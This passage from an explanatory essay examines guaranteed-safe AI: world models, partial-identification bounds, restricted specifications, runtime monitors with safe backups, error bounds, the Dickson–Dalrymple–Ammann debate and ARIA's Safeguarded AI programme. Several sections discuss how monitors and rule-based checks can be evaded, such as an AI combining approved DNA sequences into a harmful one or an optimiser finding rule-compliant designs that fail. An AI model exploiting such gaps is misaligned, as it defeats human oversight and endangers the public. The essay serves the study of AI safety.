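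One system can combine world models of different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI with a level 5 model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the society around it. Suppose an AI manages a town's electricity. Physics provides a strong model of how cables heat up, while the model of households gives only a range for how much power they might draw, say 20 to 60 megawatts. The verifier can then prove that no cable will overheat as long as demand stays in this range.

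The weak part largely determines the limit on the overall risk. If the cable model is wrong with probability at most one in a million, and demand leaves its range with probability at most one in a hundred, that limit is still about one in a hundred. Improving the cable model further would hardly lower it. Mixing levels helps most when a dangerous outcome depends only on the strong part.

### Bounds from incomplete data

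Data can sometimes supply the set. From around 1990, the economist Charles Manski developed methods for this, called partial identification. They find the range of answers compatible with the data when the assumptions are too weak to give a single answer.

Suppose the government offers 1,000 unemployed people a training course. Of the 400 who attend, 240 find work within a year. Of the 600 who don't, 240 also find work. The government wants to know what would happen if everyone had to attend.

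The data show how the 400 did after the course, but not how the other 600 would have done. Since anywhere from none to all of those 600 might have found work, the total if everyone had attended is between 240 and 840 people, or 24 to 84 per cent. By the same reasoning, if nobody had attended, between 24 and 64 per cent would have found work. The effect of the course on the employment rate is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points.

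Further assumptions narrow this range:

| Assumption | Employed if all attend | Employed if none attend | Effect of the course, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the missing outcomes | 24–84% | 24–64% | −40 to +60 |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 48–84% | 24–48% | 0 to +60 |
| In addition, those who attended were at least as employable on average as those who did not | 48–60% | 40–48% | 0 to +20 |
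| Chance alone decided who attended | 60% | 40% | +20 |

If the course never prevents anyone from finding work, the 240 people who found work without it would also have found work after attending. Together with the 240 attenders who found work, that makes at least 480 people who would have found work if everyone had attended. If the attenders were also at least as employable as the rest, at most 60 per cent of the rest would have found work after attending, because 60 per cent of the attenders did.

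With no assumption about the missing outcomes, a verifier could certify only that at least 24 per cent would find work. It could certify 45 per cent by assuming that the course never stops anyone from finding work. But that assumption may be false, because people on a course have less time to apply for jobs. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. The table shows an inspector which assumption a safety claim needs.

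Even the widest range assumes that the 400 would do as well if everyone attended. If 1,000 people with the same new skill compete for the same vacancies, fewer than 240 of the original 400 may find work. The range allows for everything we don't know about the other 600 people, but not for a change in the labour market.

### Restricting the claim to what engineers control

The verifier does not need a set of behaviours if the claim holds however people behave. In the town's electricity system, a circuit breaker can cut the current whenever it exceeds a cable's limit. Engineers can then prove that no cable will overheat, whatever households do, although this proof does not show that the hospital will keep its power.

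Dalrymple and colleagues list several such restricted claims that they consider feasible. Engineers might build a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

The synthesiser described earlier has to estimate the risk from each sequence, which requires a model of disease. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has described a simpler machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could verify this restriction from the machine's hardware and software without any biology.

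The board now makes the biological judgement. If it approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make that sequence without violating its specification. An AI might also look for approved sequences that someone could join into a harmful one. And the machine would refuse every harmless sequence that the board had not yet considered, which would hinder researchers who need to make new ones.

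Limits on money work in a similar way. If a trading program can only buy shares, and only with cash from an account that holds £1 million, it can't lose more than £1 million, whatever the market does. This would no longer be true if it could also borrow shares and sell them, because it would have to buy them back at whatever price they had reached. Even with the limit, its purchases might push up a price and mislead other investors, who could together lose more than £1 million.

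A broader specification comes closer to what people want, but it again requires a social model. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with the AI doing nothing. To check one, the verifier has to predict what would happen with and without the AI's action.

### Monitoring and deploying in stages

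Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking the world model while the AI is running. If observations don't fit the model, a monitor switches control to a simpler backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, this might mean pulling over, since switching off in traffic would be dangerous. The operator can also deploy the AI for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or stop.

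The guarantee holds only within the world model, so an operator has good reason to also want a monitor that checks whether the model still fits the world. Monitoring is therefore useful even if the guarantee is real, contrary to one critic's objection.

A monitor can detect a failure only after it has begun. Suppose a lender lets an AI set credit limits, and this raises the share of borrowers who default from 5 to 6 per cent. In a trial with 1,000 borrowers, a statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the rise less than half the time. With 10,000 borrowers, the test would almost always detect it, but by then the AI's limits would have caused about 100 extra defaults.

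A trial may also be too small to produce the most serious effects. Extra credit for 10,000 people hardly changes house prices, but the same offer to millions might. To find out, the lender would have to expand the scheme until it was large enough to cause the problem.

In other cases, early results look reassuring. In the earlier inflation example, the model's first prediction came true, so a monitor would have raised no alarm until people's expectations had changed. By then, even returning to the old policy raised unemployment. Bacteria can likewise remain resistant to an antibiotic after doctors stop using it.

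A backup is useful only if the system can still return to a safe state. Some designs check this before every step and switch to the backup while it can still recover the system. Engineers can often do this for a machine because they know how it responds to the backup. For an economy, they would need to know how people would respond to reversing a policy, which still requires a model of behaviour.

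### The probability that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability of safety with an imperfect world model, where n is the number of steps and ε is an upper limit on the chance that the model is wrong at each step. Shorter deployments raise this bound. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.37 for 100 steps and about 0.90 for 10. But ten deployments of 10 steps still total 100 steps, so the overall bound improves only if checks between deployments catch errors in the model.

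The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has made no earlier errors. The overall error rate at each step is not enough. If the model is wrong 1 per cent of the time at each of 100 steps, the errors could be spread so that every run contains exactly one, which would make the guarantee worthless.

For societies and organisms, nobody knows ε. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 0.01, a tester would need about 300 independent trials without an error. For a model that predicts the effects of economic policy each quarter, this would take 75 years.

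The trials would also have to resemble what the AI will do. A planner tends to favour actions that the model overrates, so the model can be wrong more often about the planner's choices than about the tester's. People can also adapt in ways that make earlier trials unrepresentative. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. If other drivers become more aggressive as they get used to such cars, that record no longer shows that the car is safe. The structural tests can't supply ε either, because a model can satisfy every accounting identity and still be wrong about every policy.

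The bound is still useful for working out what a guarantee would need. For 99 per cent certainty of safety over 100 steps, ε would have to be about one in ten thousand. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without an error to show that ε is that low.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that it won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He was criticizing the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier one by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark.

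Dickson first argues that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to look for faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

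A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had attributed the bolder claims of Omohundro and Tegmark to Dalrymple and colleagues. Dalrymple and colleagues count an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, so they do not require a failure rate of zero. Dickson considers a limit of even 1 per cent on the chance of making a dangerous pathogen much less interesting than a guarantee that it won't happen. This is a fair point about pathogens, but a reliable limit of 1 per cent would be valuable for many other risks. The harder problem is showing that the limit is reliable.

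Omohundro replied with the example of bridges. Engineers have design rules that keep most bridges standing for decades, and a computer could prove that a new design follows those rules. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who searched for a design that followed every rule and still collapsed could probably find one. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice is unlikely to withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that this makes better models and proofs more necessary. The objection applies to any optimiser that searches for actions within a set of rules, even if harm is not its goal.

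Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the whole human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of these proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

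Ammann replied that a safety claim can use a simpler test. If no protein of the virus can help it through the membrane of a human cell, the virus can't infect anyone, so it's enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the membrane. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It avoids simulating the whole body, but it needs a reliable prediction that two proteins will not interact, which the co-folding models described earlier cannot directly give. A test for entry into cells would also miss other dangers, such as a toxin that acts outside them. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

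Even a perfect simulator would need data on the starting state of the body or brain. Dickson mentions that a team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a guarantee need not be precise. Nobody has to know where every molecule is to show that a room will stay below 50 degrees. She is right that a correct range can replace exact data, but somebody must still show that the range is correct. Physics can help to do this for the temperature of a room, but no comparable theory exists for how people will react to a new policy.

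Critics have asked how anyone could write a set that covers every way an AI might exploit human psychology. Ammann does not claim this is possible. She recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. She also considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people, unless their differences average out.

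Such averaging requires people to act fairly independently. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of closing their account on a given day. If they decide independently, about 100 will leave that day, and almost never more than 140. But if a rumour makes them all nervous at once, thousands may leave, and a limit based on averages would fail when the bank most needed it.

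Dickson expects AI to be useful for finding proofs but much less useful for building models. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, and he doubts that adding AI systems as good as human experts would change the situation quickly. He expects major help only from an AI far beyond human level, which would be too late.

Ammann expects AI to help sooner, by drafting models and finding counterexamples for people to check. In her 2026 plan, she cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a task that might have taken engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. This counts against Dickson's timetable, but the rewrite could be checked against the original program, and a model of a society has no such original. When language models wrote world models of simple games, most of those that passed an automatic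 audit still did not match the reference. So the evidence that AI can write programs is stronger than the evidence that it can write correct models of unfamiliar systems.

**Matching a proof to a machine.** Dickson's last argument is that a buyer cannot tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, since it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Defenders propose cryptographic signatures, and hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. Both would help, but the buyer would still need to trust the hardware. Ammann lists the problem among the open questions in her plan. This argument matters less for models of societies than the others do, because confirming that the machine is the right one would not show whether the model of its users is right.

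The two sides disagree most about engineered systems and biology. They are closer on models of individual people than the tone of the debate suggests, since Ammann proposes avoiding such models where possible.

### ARIA's change of course

The programme Ammann directs is the largest practical attempt at guaranteed-safe AI described here. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, is funding it with £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing and checking world models, machine learning to use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains.

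In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the second phase of the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in an interview published that month, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that several new AI models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He now expected companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

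ARIA later cancelled another part of the plan, a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or guides physical processes. The first-round projects were to continue to their planned end. One project's team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

The applications were originally meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a verified system, with less risk than a general chatbot. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this depended on the hypothesis that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved the hypothesis false, so it chose to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it considered the need for reliable tools most urgent.

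The May 2026 plan confirmed cybersecurity as the initial focus. According to the plan, the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with a verifier had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient to AI without this safeguard. Dalrymple had also pointed out that results come faster in information technology than in physical systems.

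None of these reasons concerns whether models of societies can be accurate enough, so ARIA's change is not evidence against such models. The change does mean that the programme's first results will come from software, where engineers can specify exactly what a program should do. Success there would show that AI can produce proofs with little effort, but would reveal little about whether anyone can justify the set of human behaviours that a model assumes.

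The plan still describes scientific modelling, including models of epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies, as an important frontier. Its goal there is to make the models easier to audit and more useful for decisions, not to certify an AI that acts alone. Ammann writes that these fields may need better ways to represent uncertainty, and that verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency".

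Inspectors can already check whether a model is consistent. Software could verify that an epidemic model accounts for every person throughout a simulation, or that two joined economic models define income the same way. A minister would then know that a forecast contained no such contradictions, but would still have to ask what evidence supported its account of how people behave.
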